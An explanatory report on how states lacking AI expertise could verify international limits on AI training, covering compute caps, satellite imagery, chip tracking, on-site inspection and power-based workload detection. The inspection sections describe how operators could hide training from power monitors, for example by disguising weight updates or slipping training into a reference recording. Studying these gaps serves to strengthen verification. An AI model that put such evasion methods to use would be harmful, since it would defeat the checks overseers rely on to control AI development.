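# Can states without AI expertise verify international AI agreements?

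## What does verifying an agreement involve, and what is absorptive capacity?

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence, governments would make promises about how they, and the companies on their territory, build and use AI systems. They might promise, for example, to limit training, the stage at which a developer produces a model by running large amounts of data through specialised chips. A government that accepts a limit gives something up, and it wants to know that the others have done the same. Verification means collecting data on a party's conduct, analysing it, and judging whether the party complies. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on their verifiability, which they define as the extent to which the states involved can determine whether other states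 are complying.

That definition leaves the determining to states, which differ greatly in their ability to do it. The United States and China are currently the main frontier states, meaning states that are home to developers of the most capable AI models. They also have reconnaissance satellites and large intelligence services. Many other governments have none of these. Those governments would have to find a way to check for themselves or take the word of a great power or a treaty organisation's secretariat (its permanent staff).

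### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No binding, verified international limit on AI training exists yet. The nearest thing in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an arrangement between one government and its own industry. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a commentator who used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US government notes that the signatories wrote "believe" and "should" where a binding text would have "shall". On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord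 on Thursday* (2026).

Washington and Beijing agreed in late September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump and Xi Jinping settled on "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, later described a narrower understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions. As TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with it.

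The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called in September for measures to "pace the frontier", which means slowing the training of new models so that safety work can catch up. Both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Washington also opposes new institutions, and a White House official said it would press G20 members not to establish AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Some other governments want more. Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain have backed a non-binding, French-led declaration on sharing information about serious incidents (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree a compact in November 2027, and one of his principles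 is independent verification. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026), however, this means independent experts assessing how well companies manage their risks, not states checking on each other.

### What there is to measure

Most proposals for checking AI development start from compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a single multiplication. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model, and its size is a total number of FLOP. (Engineers also rate chips in FLOP per second, which is a speed. The two are easy to confuse.) Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Because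 data centres hold chips of many makes and ages, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents: one H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware with the computing power of one H100. The size of a run then follows from a multiplication:

total FLOP = H100-equivalents × 10^15 × seconds of running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' top speed that they reach in practice. It is always below 100% because the chips spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

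Governments worry about how a finished model behaves, but compute is easier to measure and control. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives the main reason for measuring compute instead of behaviour. Even developers cannot directly verify many properties of their own models, and the techniques for examining a model's inner workings are too weak to convince another party. Frontier training needs a great deal of compute, an amount that has doubled about every six months for a decade. The machines that provide it are physical, so an inspector can count them and a government can withhold them, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Few companies supply them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Board also notes that a developer can get around controls by renting capacity in another jurisdiction.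 A compute cap limits a model's abilities only indirectly. Two runs of equal size can produce models of quite different ability, so a state could comply with the cap and still use a better algorithm to train models more capable than the drafters intended.

### Three steps, of which the last is political

Collecting data is the most visible part of verification. Inspectors count chips, read power meters and copy a data centre's activity logs, and employees may report what they know. Analysis means using this data to estimate, for instance, how large a training run was. Judgement means deciding whether the estimate, given its uncertainty, indicates a violation.

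A proposal from November illustrates the separate steps of verification. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest checking a slowdown by first collecting logs of all of each AI company's computing work, measured in GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computation, and a GPU-hour is one of them working for an hour). Analysts would then sort the entries into research that makes models more capable and everything else, and calculate the share of each. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. They concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would itself give companies strong reasons to manipulate the figures. With extra auditing measures, they argue, the error could fall to about 6%. That would be a good result, but states would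 still have to decide what to do about a company whose measured share is slightly above the agreed one. The excess could come from measurement error, sloppiness or cheating, and although auditors can estimate how likely each is, they cannot settle how likely cheating must be to justify a response.

In agreements between states, the parties themselves decide whether one of them has violated the terms. In nuclear safeguards, inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) collect and analyse evidence, but the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, finds a state in non-compliance. Governments keep this decision partly because a finding of violation can lead to sanctions or the end of the treaty, and they will not leave a matter with those consequences to civil servants. Treaty language also tends to be vague where negotiators could not agree, so applying it means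 settling what they left open. Board members' votes can also depend on their ties to other states. A government may vote against the evidence because it needs the accused state's gas, and better inspections will not change that vote.

The political step matters for the earlier ones too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists three purposes for AI verification: detecting non-compliance, deterring it, and letting honest parties show that they comply. Deterrence works only if a government considering cheating expects other governments to believe the inspectors and act. If board members cannot follow the evidence, that government has less to fear, even if inspectors are likely to catch it.

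A hypothetical state has no frontier AI developer and no reconnaissance satellites. It sits on the board of a treaty that caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP (a round figure to simplify the arithmetic), and it must vote on whether another party secretly trained a model above the cap. The secretariat reports that its inspectors found a data centre with 50,000 H100-equivalents that ran near full power for 40 days. The accused government says the chips were serving customers, which the treaty allows. The secretariat's analysts believe the chips were used for a single training run, which they estimate at 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the cap.

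Forty days is 3,456,000 seconds, so at top speed the chips would have performed 1.73 × 10^26 operations. The analysts' figure assumes a utilisation of 60%. At 40%, the total would be 6.9 × 10^25, well below the cap. The finding therefore depends on one assumption, which could easily be in an annex. Someone who has managed large training runs would notice it, think 60% rather high, and ask about the number format, since an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A reader without that experience would have only the report's clear conclusion and the government's denial to go on.

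### Absorptive capacity

The second reader lacks what organisational researchers call absorptive capacity. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal (1990) defined the term in *Absorptive Capacity* as a firm's ability to recognise valuable outside information, assimilate it, and apply it in its business. The idea helps explain why companies pay for their own research when they could wait and buy other people's results. Doing research also teaches a company to understand the research of others.

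Cohen and Levinthal made two main claims about absorptive capacity. The first is that it depends on prior related knowledge. People take in information that connects to something they already know, so an organisation whose staff have varied backgrounds can take in more kinds of new information. The second is that it accumulates. What a firm learns in one period makes learning easier in the next, so steady investment works better than a burst. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again be able to take in new information from that field, however valuable it is.

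Here the "firm" is a foreign ministry and the "new information" is the secretariat's report. To recognise the report's value, officials would have to notice that the case depends on the utilisation figure. To assimilate it, they would have to redo the calculation and work out what else could explain 40 days of heavy power use. To apply it, they would have to turn the result into a question to the inspectors, an instruction from the capital and finally a vote. The first claim implies that a ministry with no one who knows how training works will fail at the start, because it will not know that there is anything to ask. The second implies that it cannot fix this by hiring a specialist in the week the report arrives. Because the largest training runs double in size every six months, even a ministry that built up a good team and then let it go would soon be reading about hardware its remaining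 staff had never encountered.

All this extends a theory about firms, and the evidence for it also comes from firms, so it is best treated as an analogy. Zou, Ertug and George pooled earlier studies in 2018 and found that absorptive capacity strongly predicts innovation and knowledge transfer. The link with innovation was stronger where researchers measured the capacity with surveys than where they used records such as patents, which suggests that some of the effect may come from the method of measurement. A delegate on a treaty board also only has to decide whether to believe what they learn, whereas a company has to make something out of it. Juries similarly reach verdicts on forensic evidence that no juror could have produced. Perhaps a board member needs much less knowledge than a developer has.

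This argument has some merit, but the jury comparison also gives a reason to doubt it. Jurors watch each side challenge the other's expert, under a judge who keeps order. The delegate gets only a report and a rebuttal, and the rebuttal may come from a government with some of the world's best engineers and strong reasons to mislead. Firms reading a scientific journal, by contrast, rarely face an author who is trying to deceive them.

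The claim about accumulation seems to matter least for a state that can borrow knowledge, for example from a university. Even then, the ministry has to listen to the experts, and a country can have excellent computer scientists whom its delegation has never met. Zahra and George's 2002 review of absorptive capacity separated potential capacity (acquiring and understanding knowledge) from realised capacity (transforming it and putting it to use).

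### Where a state can get its confidence

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes verification as a way for countries to pursue commitments with more confidence that others are keeping theirs. The delegate's government can look for that confidence in four places.

A state can make its own checks. It can observe other states from outside using its own tools, such as satellites and signals intelligence (the interception of communications), which arms-control treaties call national technical means. It could also send its own nationals on inspections, if the treaty allowed it. When a state makes its own checks, no other government decides what it gets to see, but it must pay for everything involved, from the sensor to the person who can interpret the result.

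An ally with better tools can brief a state that lacks AI expertise. This is cheap and may be very informative, but the ally chooses what to share, usually hides how it got the information, and has its own view of how the vote should go.

A secretariat like those that several proposed AI treaties would create can give every member the same report and explain its methods to all of them. The access and budget that members grant it limit how well it can verify compliance, and the most powerful members have the most say in both.

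The fourth place is public evidence, which includes commercial satellite photographs of data centres, company accounts, work by journalists and academics, and whistleblower testimony. Anyone can examine it and debate it openly, but it is patchy, and a state that wants to mislead others can plant false evidence.

In practice a government would draw on several of these sources at once, but their agreement may be weak evidence if they share an origin. Suppose an ally's intelligence service photographs the data centre, tips off the secretariat and leaks the picture to a newspaper. The delegate now has an ally's briefing, an inspection report and a press story that agree, and all three trace back to one photograph. To find that out, she has to ask where each source got its information, and know enough to tell whether the inspectors measured anything the photograph could not have shown.

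## What can a state learn about AI activity abroad without entering the country?

Companies such as Airbus and Planet Labs sell satellite images to anyone, so a state no longer needs an ally to supply a photograph like the one in the delegate's case. It can also study electricity use, chip makers' accounts and customs records, or talk to people who have worked at a site. It can learn a fair amount from these sources about where the chips are and who owns them, but much less about what they are used for, which is why most proposals add checks inside data centres.

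Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how far these outside methods reach. They divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: stopping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, keeping new chips out of unmonitored ones, and finding undeclared sites. As the limit is lowered, smaller sites become large enough to break it, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared sites to fail before the other two tasks.

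### Satellite images

Satellite images show a data centre's building but not the chips inside. To tell data centres from warehouses, analysts look for a combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes this method, which the research organisation uses to compile a public catalogue of large AI data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts (MW), the power that some 10,000 H100-equivalents draw. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make the site detectable. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers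 as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

The 10 MW figure comes from a small test of a classifier, a program that sorts data centres from other buildings, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could just as well be 5 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of larger sites in the test or the rate of false alarms. That rate matters in a search because a program that wrongly flags one building in a thousand produces a thousand false leads per million buildings. They acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may do better than published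 research.

Some sites well above 10 MW may also go unnoticed. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

Recognising a data centre in an image is also easier than searching a country for one. Epoch AI's researchers usually start from a written source. After the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by a professional image analyst, similarly concludes that images are good for following known sites but poor for discovering new ones, even those of 50 to 100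 MW and above, because the buildings can look too generic.

This reliance on written leads makes open countries easier to check. American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and many local governments put the documents online. A country with a controlled press and no public permits offers fewer leads, and it may well be the one that other states most want to check. The catalogue reflects the difference, since most of its sites are in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it covered facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (probably H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses, rather than individual chips). The search has since widened. On 6 November Epoch AI put its coverage at 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%, and by late November it listed 96 sites.

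Once analysts have located a data centre, they can roughly estimate its size by counting its cooling fans. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. It estimates that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Larger errors happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once calculated an impossible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

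A state can monitor known sites cheaply with satellite images, but searching a whole country for unknown ones costs far more. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $500 to $5,000 per image, photographing 100 sites four times a year would cost between $200,000 and $2 million. Prices for searching start at roughly $15 per square kilometre, so a single pass over a country the size of China would cost about $144 million, and analysts would have to examine all the images. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite show cleared land and new buildings, but at ten metres per pixel they are too coarse to show cooling equipment, which requires a resolution of about 50 centimetres or finer.

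Even free satellite images can expose a doubtful claim. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. Images on Google Earth from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Basic training in using satellite images is also easy to find, though learning to interpret them takes longer. The Center for Progressive Reform (2026), an American policy group, ran a public webinar in February on acquiring and processing them with open-source tools.

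### Electricity

Most commercial buildings use less power at night, but data centres draw it almost evenly around the clock. So do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137 in the United States. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW load but couldn't tell that AI chips caused it. A 1 MW load could come from a large hospital or a cold store. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and consider that too little to reveal a secret site.

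Electricity data are also hard to obtain. Detailed consumption records belong to the utility, so a foreign government needs the host state's cooperation or has to spy. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists grid data obtained by espionage as one of the methods a state can use on its own. An engineer could use such data to estimate roughly how many operations a site performed. A state without the data can still look for power lines and substations in satellite images. Evidence about electricity is therefore most useful for testing a suspicion raised by other evidence.

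### Sales, owners and customs records

Chip sales leave records even when the chips end up in a small building. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on its catalogue of chip owners describes how to estimate who has them. Researchers estimate total sales from the accounts of Nvidia and other makers, then divide them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. This works because a few buyers dominate. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

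Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips could be traced to a company that owned them. Of the rest, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to "other" owners, including smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects and research laboratories. Much of this is probably ordinary business that nobody has itemised. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

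A ministry could do this work with a few people who read company accounts well, and could buy commercial research where public sources are not enough. But knowing who owns the chips does not show where they are, since American companies often build abroad. It also does not show who uses them, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes a newer attempt to estimate who uses the chips, covering five developers.

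Smuggled chips are the largest gap in sales records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates from indictments and press investigations that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in breach of American export controls, with a median estimate of 660,000. A single system with that many chips, running at 40% utilisation, could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 44 days. With errors this large, sales records cannot show that a country lacks the chips for a forbidden run.

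Customs statistics offer a partial check that costs almost nothing. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Gaps like this can have innocent causes, such as different rules for goods in transit, but one this wide justifies questions. Small trading states also have their own evidence. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million.

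Koopmanschap and Barten propose going further by tracking every new chip from the factory. If that worked, members would have to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. The supply chain is narrow enough to make this plausible, but a state without chip factories would depend for this tracking on the few governments that have them.

### People and signals

Data centres need builders, ventilation technicians, hardware suppliers and researchers, and any of them might reveal what they know. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty and rates methods of locating chips by the size of the site. It rates whistleblowers as very useful for checks between states at every size from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 16. The rating is based on judgement rather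 than measurement, and it assumes a world so worried about AI that governments have signed a strict treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

A state that wants to hear from whistleblowers needs a secure channel, legal protection and perhaps money. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' funds at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million after a $415 million settlement. A small state hearing about a data centre abroad would have no fine from which to pay an informant, and might have to protect that person from a government it depends on for trade. It would also need someone with enough technical knowledge to recognise an implausible account.

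Recruiting informants inside another country requires an intelligence service with officers who speak the language and years to build contacts. Even so, Scher and colleagues rate human intelligence between states as only somewhat useful.

The heavy traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the site. Signals intelligence collected from outside would pick up little more than occasional downloads and uploads, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who did not study the method in detail. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the building, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need access to the other state's airspace.

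### The height of the cap

Proposed caps on a single training run differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten also list three higher caps. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10^25 FLOP, while *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, both propose 10^27.

At 40% utilisation, a thousand H100s perform about 4 × 10^17 operations a second, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The same calculation gives the other rows.

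| Cap (FLOP) | H100s in the example | Time to reach the cap | Power | In satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 29 days | about 1 MW | Too small to single out |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 29 days | about 10 MW | At the limit |
| 10^27 | 100,000 | 290 days | about 100 MW | Usually visible |

A developer with more time needs fewer chips. A thousand H100s would reach 10^25 operations in 290 days, so a developer could also break that cap in a building too small to single out. A site at the 10 MW limit could run 10,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. A single site that satellites might miss could therefore break any cap below that figure within a year. Reaching 10^27 there would take nearly eight years.

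More generous assumptions narrow the gap but don't close it. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip does more useful work, and estimate that 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 in about 12 days. On their figures, the yearly total at the 10 MW limit is about 3 × 10^26, still well short of 10^27. Training one model across several data centres, as Google did with early versions of Gemini, is a greater complication. Ten linked sites of 10,000 chips each could do the work of one site with 100,000, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips instead of buildings. All these figures also depend on nobody hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if there is active concealment.

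Who can check a cap therefore depends partly on how high it is. At 10^27, a ministry with commercial images and a few analysts could follow most known sites large enough to matter, at least in countries that publish permits and have a free press. At 10^24, it would be looking for 1,000 chips out of some 20 million, and would depend on inspections, intelligence and the host state's own records. Scher and colleagues account for this in their draft, which requires monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, allows two years to register the smallest ones, and relies heavily on mandatory reporting and sales records.

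A small state might therefore prefer a high cap, but there are serious arguments for a low one. Nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model. As algorithms improve, negotiators would also have to keep lowering the cap to cover the same abilities. A small state could then become unable to check the agreement even if its staff and budget stayed the same.

Caps on processing speed are easier to check from above because they limit the size of the machine. *A Narrow Path* also sets a speed cap of 10^19 operations a second, which is about 10,000 H100s running at top speed. *Keep the Future Human* sets its cap at 10^20, or about 100,000 H100s.

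### What a small state could do alone

A modest national unit might have two or three image analysts, an engineer who knows data centres, and someone who can read company accounts and customs tables. It could track the large sites listed in public catalogues, buy its own images of them, and compare what governments and companies announce with what they build. Non-governmental groups already do similar work on nuclear weapons. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, which used commercial images to identify new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur test site.

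Large intelligence services would still be the ones to intercept communications, recruit agents and place covert sensors near a site. Even specialists find it hard to judge from public information how much more these services can learn. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of Chinese compute, which suggests that its commentators do not know whether it does. Even if the US shared such an estimate with a small state, past disputes over shared intelligence would give that state reason to be careful.

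The data centre in the delegate's case, with 50,000 H100-equivalents, would draw about 50 MW. Her ministry could buy images of it, count the fans and make its own estimate of the site's size. Confirming that the chips ran near full power for 40 days would be harder. Thermal images might help. In March, the company SatVu launched a satellite that can distinguish heat sources 3.5 metres across, but the Federation of American Scientists still lists the use of thermal images on data centres as a subject for research. Even a clear heat signature would not settle the disputed question of whether the chips were training a model or serving customers, because they get hot doing either.

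## What must inspectors be able to do inside a data centre?

Inspectors inside a data centre can read the chips' serial numbers, clamp instruments onto their power cables, and ask the operator to prove what the chips computed. No treaty provides for such a visit yet, but researchers have proposed most of the steps. Suppose a team visits the site in the delegate's case. The operator has declared 50,000 H100s and says they spent the 40 days on inference, running a finished model to answer customers' requests.

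*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking that declared uses of compute comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. At a single site, inspectors have to find out whether the operator's account of what the chips did is true and complete.

### Counting the chips

In a scheme that Scher and Thiergart consider technically feasible today, each country reports where its AI chips are, and a central regulator records every owner and transfer in a register. Inspectors then visit a data centre and use the chips' unique identifiers to look for a random sample of those on the register.

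A sample is enough because of some simple arithmetic. If a share f of the chips broke the rule, one random check misses them with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The probability of finding at least one offending chip is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

When f is 1%, 300 checks give a probability of about 95%, whether the site holds 50,000 chips or five million. When f is 0.1%, reaching the same probability takes about 3,000 checks.

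The lower the cap, the smaller the share of chips that inspectors must be able to find. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year takes nearly 8,000 H100s. That is 16% of this site, so 18 checks would give 95% confidence of finding at least one of them. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, 80 chips could exceed it, and the team would need about 1,900 checks for the same confidence.

The formula assumes a complete register and an accurate record on each chip. If the operator keeps the offending chips in an unregistered hall, f is zero among the chips that inspectors can choose from, and no number of checks will find them. If the operator can alter the records, inspectors may examine an offending chip without detecting the violation. The operator must also be unable to swap chips between visits, so Scher and Thiergart would install cameras and put the gates through which equipment enters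 and leaves under joint control, as the START nuclear treaty did for missile production.

### Measuring power

A count of chips shows what a site could do, but to learn what it did, the team can measure the chips' electricity use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested how much this reveals. They clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings. The chip ran 17 language models that anyone can download, each in inference and in three kinds of training, as well as 25 non-AI tasks such as sorting. A program then classified each recording as training, inference or non-AI work.

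The program correctly classified 97% of recordings, all of them from models it had not seen before. Always guessing "training" would have scored 55%. Training stands out mainly when the chip updates the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The current dips briefly during these updates, probably because the chip spends much of that time waiting for its memory.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. They tested the detector on each disguise after it had been fitted to the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth, which hid brief updates to a small set of weights within long stretches of inference. Adding a rule to check for the dip raised this to at least 98%, though they designed the rule with this disguise in mind. The disguises slowed training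 by 28% to 69% in the four models for which they report this figure, a delay that a government might accept if it badly wanted a forbidden model.

The equipment need not be highly specialised, since cutting the sampling rate from about 10 million readings a second to 38,000 reduced accuracy only to about 95%. The larger doubts are about how closely the experiment matched real conditions. It used a single chip, whereas a frontier run uses many thousands together, and its inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts, not the word-by-word generation of answers. Inspectors would also need physical access to the site and probably a continuous presence there.

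*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) included the generation of answers. Its method records the current during permitted work and flags anything that does not resemble it, instead of teaching a program what training looks like. On one H200 running a small model, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 50,000 chips would produce about 5,700 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to monitor a sample or respond only when many chips triggered alarms at the same time.

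This method is vulnerable when inspectors make the reference recording. An operator who secretly trains a model while inspectors record supposedly permitted work can make the monitor ignore training. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of reference material made the monitor miss training that shared the chip with inference. The monitor raised no false alarms and still recognised training that ran openly, so neither its alarms nor a simple test would have exposed the sabotage. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector review the operator's code while taking the reference measurements. An electrical engineer can attach the probe, but the code review requires someone who knows AI software.

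A meter on the building's main supply would be less intrusive. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for tracking that rhythm even when it drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that operators did not try to hide. The most effective disguise, which varied the amount of work in each cycle, kept 13% of runs undetected over a whole day. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model. These results are promising, but the power data were simulated, and other machines whose power use has a similar rhythm would also trigger the detector.

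Power readings are much less informative about how much the chips computed. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these effects on Nvidia A100s, an older chip. They found that, in the worst case, a power record cannot rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. An operator may not be able to reach that limit, but a schedule the researchers designed to leave the energy total unchanged hid at least 41%.

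When the inspectors can also re-run the declared work and the operator accepts further restrictions, the limit falls to 5.9%. If the A100 result carried over to this site, even that limit would be too coarse for the delegate's case, because 5.9% of the site's capacity over 40 days would be about 10^25 operations and the disputed run exceeded the cap by only 4 × 10^24.

### Following the network traffic

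Inspectors could also copy the traffic between the chips with a network tap that both sides have examined beforehand, and compare it with the declared work. Baker and colleagues list two unsolved tasks: designing and manufacturing suitable taps, and finding a way to prove from the copied data that the chips ran only what the operator declared.

Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method that limits the traffic instead of interpreting it. The operator would divide the site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers but not the updates that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment and leave cameras behind, without seeing any code. A country with good network engineers and no AI developers could do this work.

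The limits have to be in place beforehand, so inspectors could not use them to settle a dispute about 40 days in the past. They would also hamper legitimate services that handle images or video, and developers could get around them by using training methods that need less communication.

### Replaying a training run

The most demanding check is to repeat part of the computation. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme for doing this without giving inspectors the operator's model or data. It works as follows:

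1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses its work and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. From the copy it computes a hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint, because finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the inspectors trust, while the operator keeps the copy.
2. The operator keeps a training record, which contains the settings, the data in the order of use, and checkpoints (complete copies of the model saved along the way).
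3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. An operator who does not want inspectors in the building can send the servers to a neutral site.
4. For every hash they find, the operator must supply the matching training record.
5. Inspectors pick a few stretches between checkpoints and train the model again from the start of each stretch. The result must come close to the next checkpoint. It will not match exactly, because small variations in the hardware add up.

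Step 5 takes place on a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have approved and that has no outside connection. Inspectors learn whether the record is authentic and whether the run obeyed the rules, but the weights and data stay inside.

The scheme would address the question that power readings left open in the delegate's case. If the chips served customers, hashes from different days should match the weights of a finished model, whereas training would have kept changing the weights. Inspectors could also use a small sample. A run of 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP over 40 days passes the cap about a day and a half before it ends, and only hashes from after that point prove a violation. In Shavit's example, each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, so about one chip in seven would have saved one in that time. Twenty randomly chosen chips would have about a 95% chance of including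 at least one of these.

It is harder to ensure that the hashes and records are genuine. Shavit notes that researchers had already forged records under an earlier method, called proof of learning, on which step 5 builds. An operator hiding a forbidden run has the further advantage of knowing the true record, and it may be willing to spend more compute on the forgery than the original run took. Shavit left a secure version as an open problem. The scheme also needs security features that many existing chips lacked in 2023. Some chips would have to remain exempt because there was no reliable way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

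Later proposals keep the replay but use it more widely. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator declares all the work its chips did and inspectors re-run samples of it to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. In the delegate's case, 50,000 chips over 40 days provide 48 million chip-hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 28 million, even at the chips' top speed for 16-bit arithmetic. If the operator could prove that the chips spent more than 20 million chip-hours on inference, too few would remain to complete the run in that period.

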